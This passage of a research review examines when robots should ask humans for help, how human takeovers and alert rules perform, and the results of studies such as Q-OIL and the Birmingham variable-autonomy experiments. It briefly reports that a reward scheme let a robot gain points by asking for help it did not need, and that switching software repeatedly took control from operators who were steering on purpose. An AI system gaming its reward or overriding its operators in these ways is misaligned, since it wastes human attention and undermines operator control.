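The record came from 134 simulated episodes in tunnel-like environments with narrow passages, dead ends and rough ground. At each moment, the network receives the robot's recent speed, movement and exploration progress, the time since its last alert, and a map of nearby obstacles. It estimates three things:

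- the value of asking and the value of carrying on
- how much progress the robot will make alone
- how much progress will follow if a person helps

The robot asks if asking has the higher value. The two progress estimates don't enter this comparison directly, but learning to make them forces the network to pick up information that the decision needs. The value of a choice is the reward over the next n steps plus the best value available afterwards:

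value ≈ r₀ + γr₁ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₙ₋₁ + γⁿ × (best value after n steps)

Here r is the reward at each step, and γ is a number of at most 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

The robot earns 1 point for each step that explores new ground and loses 1 for each step that doesn't. If it asks for help and a person's help leads to progress, it earns 6 to 11 points. If the help achieves nothing, the robot loses 1. When nobody answers its alert, the robot loses 1 point if it then makes progress by itself, but earns 1 if it stays stuck, since the alert was justified.

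This scheme credits the person with all the progress that follows help, including progress the robot would have made anyway. The robot could therefore score higher by asking for help even when it was doing well, as long as somebody always responded. The learned rule mostly avoided this problem. Its alerts came mostly when the robot's predicted progress was low, and among those situations it asked more often when help looked more useful.

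Jiang and colleagues first compared the rules in simulation, using software that imitated the waypoints of 27 people from an earlier study. When the software imitated novices, the robot explored 217 square metres with the learned rule and 190 with fixed thresholds. Without the two progress predictions, the learned rule's total fell to 199, so those predictions accounted for much of its advantage.

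### Twenty people and a Spot robot

Twenty people then supervised a Boston Dynamics Spot, a four-legged robot, as it explored an outdoor area. Each person did three ten-minute sessions in random order: one without alerts, one with fixed thresholds, and one with the learned rule. Under the fixed thresholds, the robot raised an alert if it moved less than 4 centimetres in 12 seconds or explored nothing new for 10 seconds. Throughout each session, people also had to check the labels the robot had given to objects in photographs, so they couldn't watch the robot all the time.

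| Average per session | No alerts | Fixed thresholds | Learned rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area explored (square metres) | 569 | 596 | 678 |
| Alerts | none | 17.0 | 10.7 |
| Alerts followed by help and progress | none | 47% | 63% |
| Rated workload (lower is easier) | 51.5 | 43.8 | 39.5 |
| Rated trust | 3.35 | 3.73 | 3.48 |

The learned rule differed from both alternatives in area and workload by statistically significant amounts. It also raised significantly fewer alerts than the fixed thresholds, though that result was close to the usual cut-off. The differences in trust were not significant, and people rated the two kinds of alert as about equally useful. Jiang and colleagues suggest that people found the fixed thresholds easier to understand because those alerts came when the robot had visibly stopped.

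After an alert, the robot took an average of 14 seconds to recover under the fixed thresholds and 11 under the learned rule, a difference that was not quite statistically significant. Multiplying these times by the average number of alerts per session gives a rough idea of where the extra area came from. The robot spent about four minutes of each session between an alert and its recovery under the fixed thresholds, and about two under the learned rule.

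This is good evidence that a rule learned in simulation can work on a real robot with real people, but weaker evidence for reinforcement learning in particular. In simulation with imitation experts, the full method explored 232 square metres and the fixed thresholds 199. LinUCB, a simpler learning method that considers only the immediate reward, explored 224. Jiang and colleagues did not try LinUCB on the Spot robot.

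The participants were mostly novices, so the claim that the rule works for experts rests on simulation. The simulated users answered every alert immediately, which real people don't do. The study covered one kind of task in one place, and the logs were not detailed enough to show which kinds of failure the alerts helped with.

### When people take over, and how well they do it

AIM relies on people stepping in when the robot's next action is bad, and most methods that learn from corrections rely on the person then doing something better. Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) tested both assumptions in *Q-OIL*. Eight people experienced in steering robots supervised a simulated arm as it learned three tasks over about 2,000 runs. The researchers also trained a strong controller for each task and used it to estimate how far each situation was from success.

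The robot's next action was about as good when people took over as when they left it alone, but before a takeover its progress had usually stalled or reversed. People seemed to tolerate a clumsy movement as long as the robot was making progress. This may partly reflect the study's instructions to intervene when the robot seemed to be failing or making too little progress.

Teegavarapu and colleagues then tried to predict takeovers in data they had set aside, in which people were in control about 8 percent of the time. A rule based on stalled progress caught 61 percent of these moments, but only 17.5 percent of the moments it flagged were real takeovers. A rule based on bad actions caught 45 percent, and 11 percent of its flags were correct. The progress rule did better on both measures, but a robot that followed it would make about five in six of its requests when the person had not stepped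 in.

The corrections were not very good either. The person's action was better than the robot's in only 51.8 to 69.9 percent of corrections, when choosing between the two at random would give 50 percent. Where the best action leads to success in 20 steps, the average action during a takeover would lead to success in about 63, compared with about 38 for the average action in a full human demonstration. In 30.1 percent of takeovers, the robot was further from success at the end than at the start.

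These figures may slightly understate how well the participants did. The estimates of progress come from a controller with its own way of doing each task, so a person who starts to grasp an object from the other side might appear to lose progress while following a good plan. Teegavarapu and colleagues found signs of such differences in strategy, but these differences don't explain why people's takeovers scored so much worse than demonstrations by people. A likely reason is that a person taking over has to start from a bad situation the robot has created, with little time to understand it.

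Q-OIL, a learning method, treats a human takeover as a hint about what to try. It gives the robot a small bonus for the person's actions, but judges the resulting situations with a separate estimate based only on task success. Otherwise, the robot's mistakes before a takeover would look valuable because they led to a bonus. On a real two-armed robot that had to put a bottle into the side pocket of a backpack, Q-OIL succeeded in 50 percent of trials, while a method that combined ordinary reinforcement learning with copying the person's corrections never completed the task.

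### What the log leaves out

When the progress rule flags a moment at which nobody took over, the log can't show whether the flag was a false alarm, because the robot may have been fine or the person may have been looking elsewhere. Suppose a robot needs help 100 times, and its supervisor steps in on 60 of those occasions and on 20 others when the robot would have coped. A robot that learned to reproduce this log perfectly would get a perfect score when tested against it, even though it would ask for help 20 times without needing it and fail to ask 40 times when it needed help.

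Random lapses in a supervisor's attention are less of a problem than lapses with a pattern. If a supervisor catches a certain kind of failure 60 percent of the time, the robot can still learn that such situations often lead to a takeover, and with a low enough threshold it will also ask for help in the cases the supervisor would miss. But a supervisor who can't see behind the robot's arm will never take over for a failure there, no matter how long the log is.

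Many logs also leave out the runs in which the lack of a takeover did the most damage, where nobody helped and the robot failed. A team loses these runs if it keeps only successful ones. The runs that Sirius learned from all ended in success, because its operator stepped in whenever the robot needed help.

The gap grows once people stop watching and wait for the robot to ask. They then take over only when it asks, so its next round of training data contains no corrections from situations where it should have asked but didn't. A competence-aware system has the same problem if it mistakes a supervisor's inattention for approval.

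The log also reflects the habits of the people who took over. *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026), which supplied the data for Jiang and colleagues, found that experts and novices differed significantly in when they intervened and where they placed waypoints. The situation mattered more than expertise, which is encouraging for learning a general rule. But Sirius had only one operator per task, and a robot that learns from one cautious person will probably ask too often for everyone else. The agents in Electric Elves had earlier made bad mistakes after learning from their own users' answers.

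Reaction time adds another bias. If an operator needs two seconds to respond to a mistake, a robot that learns to ask at the moment of takeover will ask two seconds late. A remote helper will then add more delay, because they have to look at the picture before doing anything.

### Replaying, weighting and filtering

The log also can't show what the robot would have done without the takeover. In a simulation, researchers can find out by restoring the same moment and letting the robot continue alone. Jiang and colleagues did this for 40 randomly chosen moments, and the robot explored an average of 7.7 square metres more with help than without it. This partly answers the objection to their reward scheme, because help caused extra progress on average. But the average doesn't show which requests were worthwhile, and the robot still learned from all the progress that followed help. Training it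 on the difference between the two replays would teach it more directly when help is useful.

*FailPoint-X* (2026) uses replays to vary the time of the takeover. An annotator marks the period in which a failure may have begun, usually 10 to 40 video frames long. The software picks ten frames from it at random, and an operator tries to rescue the robot from each one. This gives both early and late rescues for the same failure, while an ordinary log has one at most. The operator succeeded in 88.8 percent of cases, which suggests that a person can often still rescue the robot after a failure has started. But one person did all the annotation and steering and knew a failure was coming, while a supervisor would have to notice it.

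A real robot can't return to exactly the same moment, so UniIntervene++ instead uses solo periods, which show directly what the robot can do without help. These periods are acceptable when the robot might drop a ring, but not when it might hit a pedestrian.

Researchers can also weight takeovers according to what happened next. Jiang and colleagues do this with a reward that penalises a request if the help achieves nothing. Sirius gives every takeover the same high weight, whether or not it worked well. That seems too generous if nearly a third of takeovers set the task back, as they did in the experiment by Teegavarapu and colleagues.

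*Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), a study with up to 96 robots, filters the takeovers instead. Human operators watched the robots and corrected them during tasks such as packaging phones. The software learned only from stretches in which the person was in control for a full second, and it discarded the start of each takeover, when people hesitate or jerk the controls. It also ignored the examples in each training batch that differed most from what the robot would have done, usually 5 to 10 percent.

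Dropping the start of a takeover is sensible for learning how to act. Ignoring the most surprising examples is riskier, because a correction that differs greatly from the robot's plan may be either an operator's mistake or what the robot needs to learn. The paper cautions that a large difference doesn't prove the person was wrong. Both filters would remove useful evidence for learning when to ask, since hesitation after a takeover may show that the person had trouble understanding the situation.

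After this initial stage, the robots stopped learning from human corrections. When a robot failed, the software took up to three seconds of data from shortly before the end of the attempt and searched the whole fleet's successful runs for similar moments. The robots then practised more on what had worked in those moments. People still reset the equipment and recorded whether each attempt had succeeded. With 96 robots, the success rate for packaging phones rose from 79.2 to 98.3 percent, measured over 120 trials on two robots that had contributed no training data.

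With this approach, robots need help less often, but they don't learn when to ask for it. In the final phone-packaging test, the robots still failed in 2 of 120 trials, and their training had not prepared them to call someone before failing.

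## Design comparisons of how much each human decision covers

Granularity is the amount of robot activity that one human decision covers. A rule for when a robot should ask doesn't specify granularity. Someone helping the storeroom robot, for example, might approve a single movement of its arm or the whole trip to fetch the pump.

The table gives five settings for the storeroom robot. A subtask is one job, such as grasping the box. A subgoal is a state that takes several subtasks to reach, such as having the pump on a trolley.

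| Unit of decision | What the person must know | How often the robot needs them | How far an error can travel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every control step (blending) | Where the arm is and what surrounds it, moment by moment | Constantly | A fraction of a second of motion |
| Waypoint | The layout ahead and the robot's place in it | Every few seconds or minutes | To the next waypoint |
| Subtask | The state of the objects involved | Every minute or so | To the end of the subtask |
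| Subgoal | What the finished stage should look like | A few times per task | Through several subtasks that build on it |
| Whole plan | The goal, the building and the robot's abilities | Once | To the end of the task, unless someone is watching |

How much each decision covers also affects which errors a person can see. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a survey of AI agents, points out that a user who approves a high-level plan can't catch a mistake in a low-level detail. Someone who approves "fetch the pump from shelf 4" may notice that it should be shelf 5, but not that the gripper will close two centimetres too high.

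One remedy is to let people choose how closely to look. *SHRIMP* (Schroder, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes an interface in which a language model turns a typed request into a plan for two robot arms. The person can step through the plan in a physics simulation and edit it before the real arms move. One line of the plan, "pick and place", expands into nine smaller actions. Thirty-five people planned kitchen tasks with the full interface and with two reduced versions. They reported more control and found the robot more transparent with the full interface than with a version that hid the plan. However, these are ratings, and people can feel in control of a plan while overlooking an error in it.

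### Blending at every control step

With continuous blending, nobody approves anything. Trautman (2015), in *A Unified Approach to 3 Basic Challenges in Shared Autonomy*, treats each joystick command as evidence about the path the operator wants, and combines it with a prediction of the robot's own path. In its simplest form, this is a weighted average:

blended command = (w_H × human command + w_R × robot command) / (w_H + w_R)

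Each weight is one divided by the variance of its command, so the less certain command counts for less. Suppose the operator steers 10 degrees left, with a standard deviation of 2 degrees, while the robot would go straight ahead, with a standard deviation of 4. The weights are 1/4 and 1/16, so the robot turns 8 degrees left. If the operator's command arrives two seconds late, the operator may want something else by then. Raising the operator's standard deviation to 4 to account for this cuts the turn to 5 degrees. Control therefore shifts gradually towards the robot as the link gets worse, without a separate decision to switch.

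The method depends on accurate uncertainty estimates. If the software overestimates how reliable the operator's commands are, the robot will follow bad ones, and if it underestimates their reliability, the robot will override good ones. Averaging the operator's and robot's commands can also give a worse result than either command. If the operator steers left of a pillar and the robot steers right, the average goes into the pillar. Trautman's full model instead looks for the most probable pair of human and robot paths. The paper sets out the mathematics but doesn't report a trial.

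### A task with 20 steps

Suppose a task has 20 steps, each with a 2 percent chance of error, so the expected number of errors is 0.4. The catch rates below are invented.

| What the person approves | Errors caught | Expected errors left |
|---|---|---|
| Every step | 90% | 0.04 |
| Four subgoals | 80% | 0.08 |
| One plan | 50% | 0.20 |
| Every step, out of habit | 70% | 0.12 |

Approving every step works best if people pay attention, but it requires five times as many decisions as approving subgoals and does worse once people catch fewer than 80 percent of errors. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Perplexity and Anthropic, which both make software agents, identify approval fatigue as a core weakness, in which users get used to prompts and approve them without scrutiny.

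To replace the invented figures, a designer would have to plant known errors at each level of detail and count how many of them people catch, when fresh and after hours of approvals. They would also need the error rate for each kind of step, the time each approval takes, and how often people reject steps that were fine. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* adds to this list the quality of the intervention, the mental load and whether the system recovered. Errors with a common cause need separate treatment, because a misaligned camera could spoil every grasp in the task.

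The table also ignores the work an error spoils before someone notices it. Suppose a person checks the results after every k steps and always finds any error, and the robot then redoes everything from the faulty step onwards. On average, it redoes (k + 1)/2 steps per error. If a step takes 20 seconds and a check takes 10, the extra time for the whole task is roughly

10 × 20/k + 0.4 × 20 × (k + 1)/2 seconds

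This comes to 208 seconds with a check after every step, 64 with a check after every five or ten steps, and 94 with a single check at the end. The best interval is the square root of 2 × check time / (error rate × step time), which is about seven steps here. If the robot made four times as many errors, the best interval would be half as long.

Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, developed a fuller model of this kind for software agents that carry out long computer tasks. The 48 participants finished their tasks 13.54 percent faster with the model's intermediate checks than with a single check at the end, and 39 of them preferred the intermediate checks. The study didn't test approval of every step, so it supports intermediate checks only over a single final one. Early checks should matter more for robots, because a robot can't undo dropping a pump the way a software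 agent can usually redo a spreadsheet.

### Sliding control of single subtasks

Sellner and colleagues tested switching control between a person and the Carnegie Mellon assembly robots for single subtasks, and even separately for an action and its monitoring. Three robots built a square frame from four beams and four connectors: one carried the cameras, a crane held each connector still, and the third pushed the beam in. The robots were good at docking a beam but sometimes couldn't tell when it was fully in, because the clearance was about as small as their measurement error, so a person could monitor the docking while the robot performed it. When the cameras lost sight of a marker, a person was better than the software at guessing where to point them but worse at recognising the marker.

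The task in each of the main experiment's 120 runs was to build one side of the frame. The operators were two members of the project, because novices were still three times slower than experts after 14 hours of training. The robots alone succeeded in 75 percent of runs, compared with an average of 96 percent under full teleoperation. Success rates with sliding autonomy mostly fell between those two rates. Average times for successful runs ranged from 729 to 911 seconds under teleoperation and from 437 to 492 seconds in the modes that involved autonomy. The operators rated their workload with sliding autonomy at about half that of teleoperation.

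Each extreme had 24 runs, so the difference between 75 and 96 percent is only about five successes. But if the four sides of a frame succeed or fail independently, the robots alone would finish 32 percent of complete frames and teleoperators 85 percent.

The software chose who should make the next attempt at a subtask by comparing expected times:

expected time = P(success) × time to succeed + P(failure) × (time lost + expected time for the rest)

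The software estimated these from the operator's and the robots' past attempts. As a result, the better an operator was, the more often the robots asked for help. One operator found this frustrating in the version where only the robots could start a switch of control. The operator couldn't easily hand a subtask back either, since the software would repeat the calculation and probably return it.

Fine-grained switching also requires the operator to work out what is going on repeatedly. In a second experiment, people generally understood the scene better with more views and longer replays, but beyond a certain point the extra material took more time to absorb than it saved.

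These results favour mixing human and robot control over using either alone. They don't show that control has to shift between person and robot for each subtask, because Sellner and colleagues didn't test a coarser version in which the person took over a whole side at once.

### Joystick, junction and region commands

*Experiments in Human-Robot Teams*, a Brigham Young University study by Nielsen, Goodrich and Crandall, varied how much each command covered. One person used three robots to map an indoor environment. The person could drive a robot by joystick, tell it what to do at the next junction, or send it to explore a region by itself. The table shows the average time to finish the map and the workload, on a scale from 0 to 1, for each way of controlling the third robot.

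| Commands for the other two robots | Third robot: region | Third robot: junction | Third robot: joystick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both junction | 675 s, 0.20 | 569 s, 0.23 | 525 s, 0.63 |
| One junction, one region | 773 s, 0.09 | 675 s, 0.20 | 610 s, 0.62 |
| Both region | 984 s, 0.06 | 773 s, 0.09 | 775 s, 0.59 |

Giving the robots less autonomy generally sped up the work and raised the workload, but far from proportionally. Moving the third robot from region to junction commands saved between 98 and 211 seconds and added at most 0.11 to the workload. Moving it from junction commands to the joystick saved at most 65 seconds and raised the workload to around 0.6.

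Only four people took part, and the researchers measured workload from joystick movements, mouse speed, clicks and switches between robots. This measured how busy people's hands were, so the joystick was almost guaranteed a high workload score. Nobody drove more than one robot by joystick, because the researchers expected the workload to be too high.

The same group's later maze experiment with three robots had the opposite result for speed. Teams generally finished faster when more of the robots took region commands (Crandall, Nielsen and Goodrich, 2003, *Towards Predicting Robot Team Performance*). Those robots could plan a path to a marker on the map, whereas the mapping robots explored by following walls. This probably explains part of the reversal, because large commands work well if the robot is good at filling in the details.

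A test with a real robot in a condemned building supports the same conclusion. Lists of waypoints had outperformed junction commands in simulation, but Crandall and colleagues found that junction commands gave better peak performance with the real robot. Performance with junction commands still fell faster when the operator looked away. The robot's estimate of its position was imprecise, so waypoints on the map didn't always match the right places in the building.

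Commands that cover more of a task need not slow experts down. In *Experimental Assessment of Human–Robot Teaming for Multi-step Remote Manipulation with Expert Operators*, 12 experts controlled a two-armed robot either directly or with software that helped plan its movements. Task times were similar, but the planning help reduced repeated grasps, collisions and workload.

### Letting a planner choose the person's part

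Robinson (2021), in *Variable autonomy assignment algorithms for human-robot interactions*, ranked the parts of a task by how often the robot failed at them, so that a person could take over the least reliable parts first. In one test, a robot picked objects from a cluttered table while a person made none, one or two of the decisions.

| What the person decides | Failures | Average time |
|---|---|---|
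| Nothing | 45% | 29 s |
| Position | 20% | 51 s |
| Gripper angle | 10% | 56 s |
| Which object | 15% | 55 s |
| Which object and gripper angle | 5% | 52 s |
| Position and gripper angle | 5% | 61 s |

Involving the person at all added more than 20 seconds, but a second decision added little more time. If a robot has to interrupt someone anyway, it may as well ask about everything it is likely to get wrong with that object. The failure rates are all multiples of 5 percent, so each probably comes from a small number of runs.

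Robinson's second method searches for the division of work with the lowest expected score, which is measured in seconds and accounts for both time and failures. A mobile robot had to disinfect a door handle in seven subtasks, and 15 people supplied the data on human performance. The score was 85.9 seconds with a person doing everything, 50.7 with the robot doing everything, and 42.2 with the best mixture. In that mixture, the person did three consecutive subtasks: lining up the robot, correcting its tracking of the handle, and marking the handle's extent.

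The best plan can differ between people, though the difference may not matter. For a slow operator with a manual cost of 120.1 seconds, the software chose a plan that also had the person position the arm, at a cost of 48.3 seconds. For the same operator, the average operator's plan would have had a cost of 48.5 seconds, and a plan without any human help 50.7 seconds.

### Calling the person in at contact

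*Assistron* (Song, Fu and colleagues, 2026) involves the person according to the phase of a robot arm's movement. The arm uses an existing vision-language-action model without retraining it. The model usually reaches towards the right object but often fumbles the grasp, so Assistron leaves the reaching to the model and brings the person in just before the arm makes contact.

The system calls on the person only when a small network predicts from the wrist camera that contact is near and the model is about to open or close the gripper. The person then guides the arm with a joystick, and the model takes over again after the grasp or release. The person can also step in at any other time. While the person and the model share control, the software treats the joystick command as evidence about the intended movement, much as Trautman does, and steers the model's motion towards that movement. In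 a separate test on one task, this produced shorter paths than a simple weighted blend of the two commands.

Seventeen novices had seven minutes to open a drawer and put away four objects. They completed 91.3 percent of the subtasks with Assistron, 96.3 percent with only a joystick, and 13.7 percent when they could only give the model spoken instructions. Assistron took slightly longer than the joystick (324.5 seconds versus 305.9), but people were active for only 56.5 percent of that time, or about 183 seconds, including time spent speaking. They reported less mental and physical effort with Assistron than with the joystick, but also less trust.

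Calling the person at contact makes sense when most failures are bad grasps, but it doesn't help when the model misinterprets the task. In one run, the arm opened the drawer and stayed there instead of going to fetch a grape, so the user had to pull it away. The contact detector was also wrong on nearly a fifth of test images. Song and colleagues didn't compare contact with other moments for calling the person, so some of the benefit may come simply from having a person available. The participants were able-bodied, while the system is meant for people with motor impairments.

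### How to word the question

The storeroom robot could ask "Is this the right box?" or "Which box should I take?" The first, a confirm-or-reject question, is quick to answer and gives the robot a reply it can use, but people can answer it without looking. If the robot proposes the right box 92 percent of the time, a helper who always presses "yes" will be right 92 percent of the time, and most of their log will match a careful helper's. The helper has to look at the shelf to answer the second, open question.

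A "no" also gives the robot little information, since it rules out one box without identifying the right one. Amazon's platform for software agents offers both approaches, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*. The platform uses simple confirmation for straightforward actions and returns control to the person when they need to change details or add context.

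Open questions take longer, and the answer may be useless to the robot ("the one behind the blue thing"). A good compromise is to limit the form of the answer without suggesting which answer to give. For example, Robinson's operators pointed at an object in the camera picture or turned a line to set the gripper's angle. A lettered list of plans, like the one Ren and colleagues used, would also work.

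No controlled study seems to have compared these kinds of question on robots. Closed questions are probably fine for routine choices that are easy to reverse. They are riskier when a wrong "yes" or "no" could hurt someone, as when a robotaxi's remote helper wrongly answered a question about a school bus.

### Fixed and variable decision points

Fixed decision points, such as one before the robot unplugs anything, let managers plan staffing in advance, and an auditor only has to look for missing approvals. An overconfident robot also can't skip these points. If a system with variable decision points acted without requesting approval, the auditor has to reconstruct what the software estimated at the time and judge whether the estimate was reasonable.

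Variable decision points use people's attention more efficiently. In the 20-step task, suppose four steps each have an 8 percent chance of error and the other 16 each have a 0.5 percent chance, which still gives 0.4 expected errors. If a person catches 90 percent of the errors in the steps they're asked to approve, asking about only the four risky steps prevents 0.29 errors, while asking about all 20 prevents 0.36. A fifth of the interruptions gives 80 percent of the benefit. A fixed list is enough if the same four steps are always risky, but the decision points have to vary if the risk depends on changing conditions, such as whether a label is smudged that day.

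Recent work on software agents tends to combine set checkpoints with requests that arise during the work. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends confirmation when the next action is irreversible, ambiguous or outside the usual scope. Irreversible actions can be listed in advance, but ambiguity has to be judged at the time. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) also uses both methods, and warns that reviews get worse when requests are too frequent or rushed.

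A robot could have a short list of actions that always need approval and a variable trigger for everything else. Assistron suggests another compromise, with a fixed rule but variable timing. The user can expect a call at each grasp or release, and an auditor can compare the calls with the record of gripper movements to find any grasps or releases the detector missed.

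## Experiments on whether the person or the robot should switch control

Experiments have compared robots whose level of autonomy the person, the software or both can switch.

The best argument for letting the person switch control is that only they know for certain what they want the robot to do. An operator who stops in a corridor to look at a leaking pipe has changed the goal without telling the software, which detects only that the robot has stopped making progress. People can also act before anything goes wrong, for example by taking over just before rough ground. They are usually held responsible for the outcome, too. In *Variable Autonomy through Responsible Robotics*, a review of 42 papers, Reinmund, Salvini and colleagues (2024) ask who should be accountable if control over a robot can change unexpectedly. This question is much easier to answer if only the operator can switch control,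 and the operator is then also less likely to misread the current mode.

The argument for automatic switching is that whatever makes someone drive badly, such as a radio call, also makes them slow to notice. Chiou, Bieksaite and colleagues (2016) point out in *Experimental analysis of a variable autonomy framework* that an operator may be too preoccupied with the cause of the problem to hand over control. Deciding when to switch is also extra work, and an operator who has lost the radio link can't switch at all.

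Mixed initiative, in which either the person or the software can switch control, should catch more problems because the two miss different ones. But it can also do harm, because mistaken switches take time and attention to undo, and the two may repeatedly reverse each other's switches.

### Switching compared with a single mode

Chiou and colleagues at the University of Birmingham first tested whether people benefit from being able to switch control. Participants steered a simulated wheeled robot through an 11 by 13.5 metre maze and back, guided only by its camera picture and a map. They drove it with a joystick in teleoperation mode, while in autonomy mode they clicked on a place on the map and the robot drove itself there.

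The researchers made each mode work badly in a different part of the maze. In one stretch, they added random noise to the robot's laser range finder, which made the robot worse at locating itself and avoiding obstacles. In another, an experimenter gave the operator ten cards, each showing two three-dimensional shapes, and the operator had to say whether the shapes were identical or mirror images. The instructions were to give the cards priority and to drive only if the workload allowed. Each problem occurred once on the way out and once on the way back.

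Twenty-three people provided usable data. Each did one run in each mode and another in which they could switch modes by pressing a button. The score is the completion time plus 10 seconds per collision. Workload comes from a standard questionnaire, with higher numbers meaning harder work.

| Average per run | Joystick only | Autonomy only | Operator switches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time (seconds) | 429.6 | 483.9 | 413.6 |
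| Collisions | 2.43 | 0.61 | 0.57 |
| Score (lower is better) | 453.9 | 490.0 | 419.2 |
| Workload | 47.8 | 35.2 | 41.4 |

Operator switching scored significantly better than either fixed mode. It was only 16 seconds faster than the joystick, and more than half of its 35-second advantage in score came from avoiding collisions. With the joystick, most collisions happened while people were trying to drive and answer the cards at once.

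The experiment favoured switching, because each fixed mode was likely to do badly for a stretch. A set of cards on the desk is also easy to notice, so the result shows only that people can switch sensibly when they know trouble has started, not how they would cope with trouble that builds up unnoticed.

### How the automatic switcher works

Chiou, Hawes and Stolkin (2021), in *Mixed-initiative Variable Autonomy for Remotely Operated Mobile Robots*, added software that can also change the mode. It compares the robot's current progress with the progress it should be making. A route planner uses the map and the destination to calculate how fast the robot would be moving if there were no unexpected obstacles or sensor noise. The software subtracts the robot's actual speed and smooths the result, so that a brief pause has little effect:

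smoothed error = 0.06 × (expected speed − actual speed) + 0.94 × previous smoothed error

A stationary robot produces a difference of 0.1 metres per second, the largest the system allows. If the smoothed error starts at zero, it reaches about 0.027 after five updates and exceeds 0.07 after twenty.

At first, Chiou and colleagues had the software switch whenever the smoothed error exceeded 0.07. They found this threshold by replaying the 2016 runs to find the settings that best reproduced when operators had switched. In a small pilot test, the software switched too often to be practical.

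The next version used fuzzy logic, in which an error can count as partly "medium" and partly "large" instead of changing category at a fixed point. The software switched modes when the error was large, unless the robot was reversing, since an operator who is backing up is probably trying to get out of a tight spot. If the person or robot in control made too little progress, the other took over. The software didn't check whether the one taking over could fix the problem.

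### A gain in simulation that may be practice

Sixteen of the original participants returned seven months later and drove through the same maze twice more. In one run only the software could switch modes, and in the other the operator could too. The table compares these runs with the same people's earlier runs.

| Average per run | Operator switches (seven months earlier) | Software switches | Either switches |
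|---|---|---|---|
| Time (seconds) | 418.5 | 392.3 | 374.2 |
| Collisions | 0.63 | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| Time for a set of cards (seconds) | 40.0 | 33.2 | 34.5 |
| Workload | 43.6 | 28.9 | 33.2 |
| Mode switches | 10.4 | 3.1 | 13.6 |

Mixed initiative was 44 seconds faster than operator switching, but by then people had practised both the maze and the card task. The software made only 1.3 of the 13.6 switches in an average mixed run, and none for four of the 16 people. To account for the whole improvement directly, each of its switches would have had to save about 34 seconds. It may also have helped indirectly, by letting people concentrate on the cards. One participant said that even a completely neglected robot would at least do "something meaningful". Practice could explain much of the gain, and Chiou and colleagues acknowledge that it may have affected the results.

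The comparison between the two new conditions is fairer, because people did both after the same gap and in varying order. Mixed initiative was 18 seconds faster than switching by software alone, which was a significant difference, although people found it slightly harder work. The most reliable result is therefore that letting the operator switch control as well as the software saved time, while there is weaker evidence that adding software switching to operator switching helped.

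Operators also switched more than they needed to, since the software alone needed only about three switches per run. People who switched often in the first experiment also switched often with mixed initiative (a correlation of 0.85), but those who switched more did not perform better. Habit or preference probably explains much of this switching. It might also explain why the pilot software switched so often, since its settings came from these operators.

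### A contest for control on a real robot

The next experiment used a real robot on one floor of a university building. Twelve people, eight of whom had been in the earlier experiment, used it to search two offices and an open area for hazard signs and "victims". A toy meerkat stood for a living victim and a teddy bear for a dead one. As a distraction, operators had to mark their finds on a paper floor plan after leaving each area. An unmapped box narrowed one office doorway, shiny surfaces disturbed the laser, and one office had weak Wi-Fi.

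| Average per run | Joystick only | Operator switches | Either switches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time (seconds) | 366.3 | 327.9 | 349.5 |
| Workload | 38.9 | 25.9 | 29.9 |
| Errors on the floor plan | 1.42 | 0.83 | 1.50 |
| Mode switches | none | 9.1 | 15.1 |

Operator switching was again significantly faster than the joystick. Mixed initiative did not differ significantly from either, so it had no demonstrated benefit over giving the operator a button. It averaged 22 seconds slower than operator switching, but with 12 people the difference could be due to chance.

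The number of switches did rise significantly, and Chiou and colleagues attribute this to what they call a conflict for control. Some operators drove up to a hazard sign to read it, or had to manoeuvre past the box. The software still had the middle of the room as their destination, so it counted the detour as poor progress and switched to autonomy. The operators then took control back. The software could not switch again for a couple of seconds after each switch, but this did not prevent the conflict.

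On average, the software made 3.4 switches per run, and operators made about 2.6 more than when only they could switch. This is consistent with operators undoing roughly three-quarters of the software's switches, though the averages can't show which operator switches reversed the software's. Runs with more software switches also took longer (a correlation of 0.68). Either the contests over control wasted time or the software stepped in more often for people who were already struggling.

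Participants generally trusted the software, but some thought it redundant because pressing the button was easy enough. Participants also found it intrusive at times and felt they couldn't drive freely. This problem hadn't arisen in the simulated maze, which had only one route and nothing to inspect, so the operator and the software nearly always had the same goal.

Chiou and colleagues suggest that the software should predict what the operator is trying to do, explain its switches, and let the operator refuse a switch during a manoeuvre. A simpler remedy might be to check whether the operator is using the joystick. If the joystick is idle and the robot is stationary, the operator is probably neglecting the robot, but if the operator is steering, they probably have a reason for the detour. This check would miss people who are steering badly, but it would stop the software from taking control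 from someone who is reading a sign.

### Automation the user adjusts and automation that adjusts itself

Human-factors researchers often call automation adaptable if the user adjusts it and adaptive if it adjusts itself. Adaptive automation should reduce workload because the user doesn't have to decide when to change it. The Birmingham results partly support this. In the maze, people reported the lowest workload when the software did all the switching, and in the first experiment they found operator switching harder than plain autonomy.

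But in the real building, average workload was slightly, though not significantly, higher with mixed initiative than with operator switching. Self-adjusting automation saves effort only if its adjustments are usually right, since the operator has to correct the wrong ones. People also care about more than workload. In the 2016 experiment, participants described operator switching as more stressful than autonomy but also "more fun", and many strongly preferred it.

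A related choice is who should lead when both are involved. In *I Call Shotgun!*, Bruemmer, Boring and colleagues (2004) had more than 100 novices use a robot for a real search task. Performance was better when the robot drove and the person gave occasional directions than when the person drove with the robot's support. In the Birmingham maze, by contrast, autonomy alone was slowest, but the researchers had deliberately disrupted the robot's navigation. Chiou and colleagues criticise the novice study for not giving participants standardised training. Who should lead seems to depend largely on how well the robot drives in the particular place.

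### Sixteen search missions

If the robots are good enough, letting the operator switch control may add little. Robinson, Williams and colleagues (2022), in *Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy*, tested this with robots from the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, a competition to find objects such as ropes, helmets and mannequins underground. They reanalysed four earlier cave runs and carried out 12 controlled runs at an outdoor test site. In the cave runs, operators drove the robots by remote control only 3.6 percent of the time, which suggested that the robots might manage alone.

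In each controlled run, a team of three or four robots, tracked and four-legged, had 30 minutes to find 16 objects. Two expert operators, each with about 100 hours of experience, did three pairs of runs. They could intervene whenever they liked in one run of each pair and could not direct the robots in the other. In these autonomous runs, the operator still confirmed the robots' finds, and a safety observer followed each robot with an emergency stop.

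| Course and operator | Objects found with operator control | Objects found without it |
|---|---|---|
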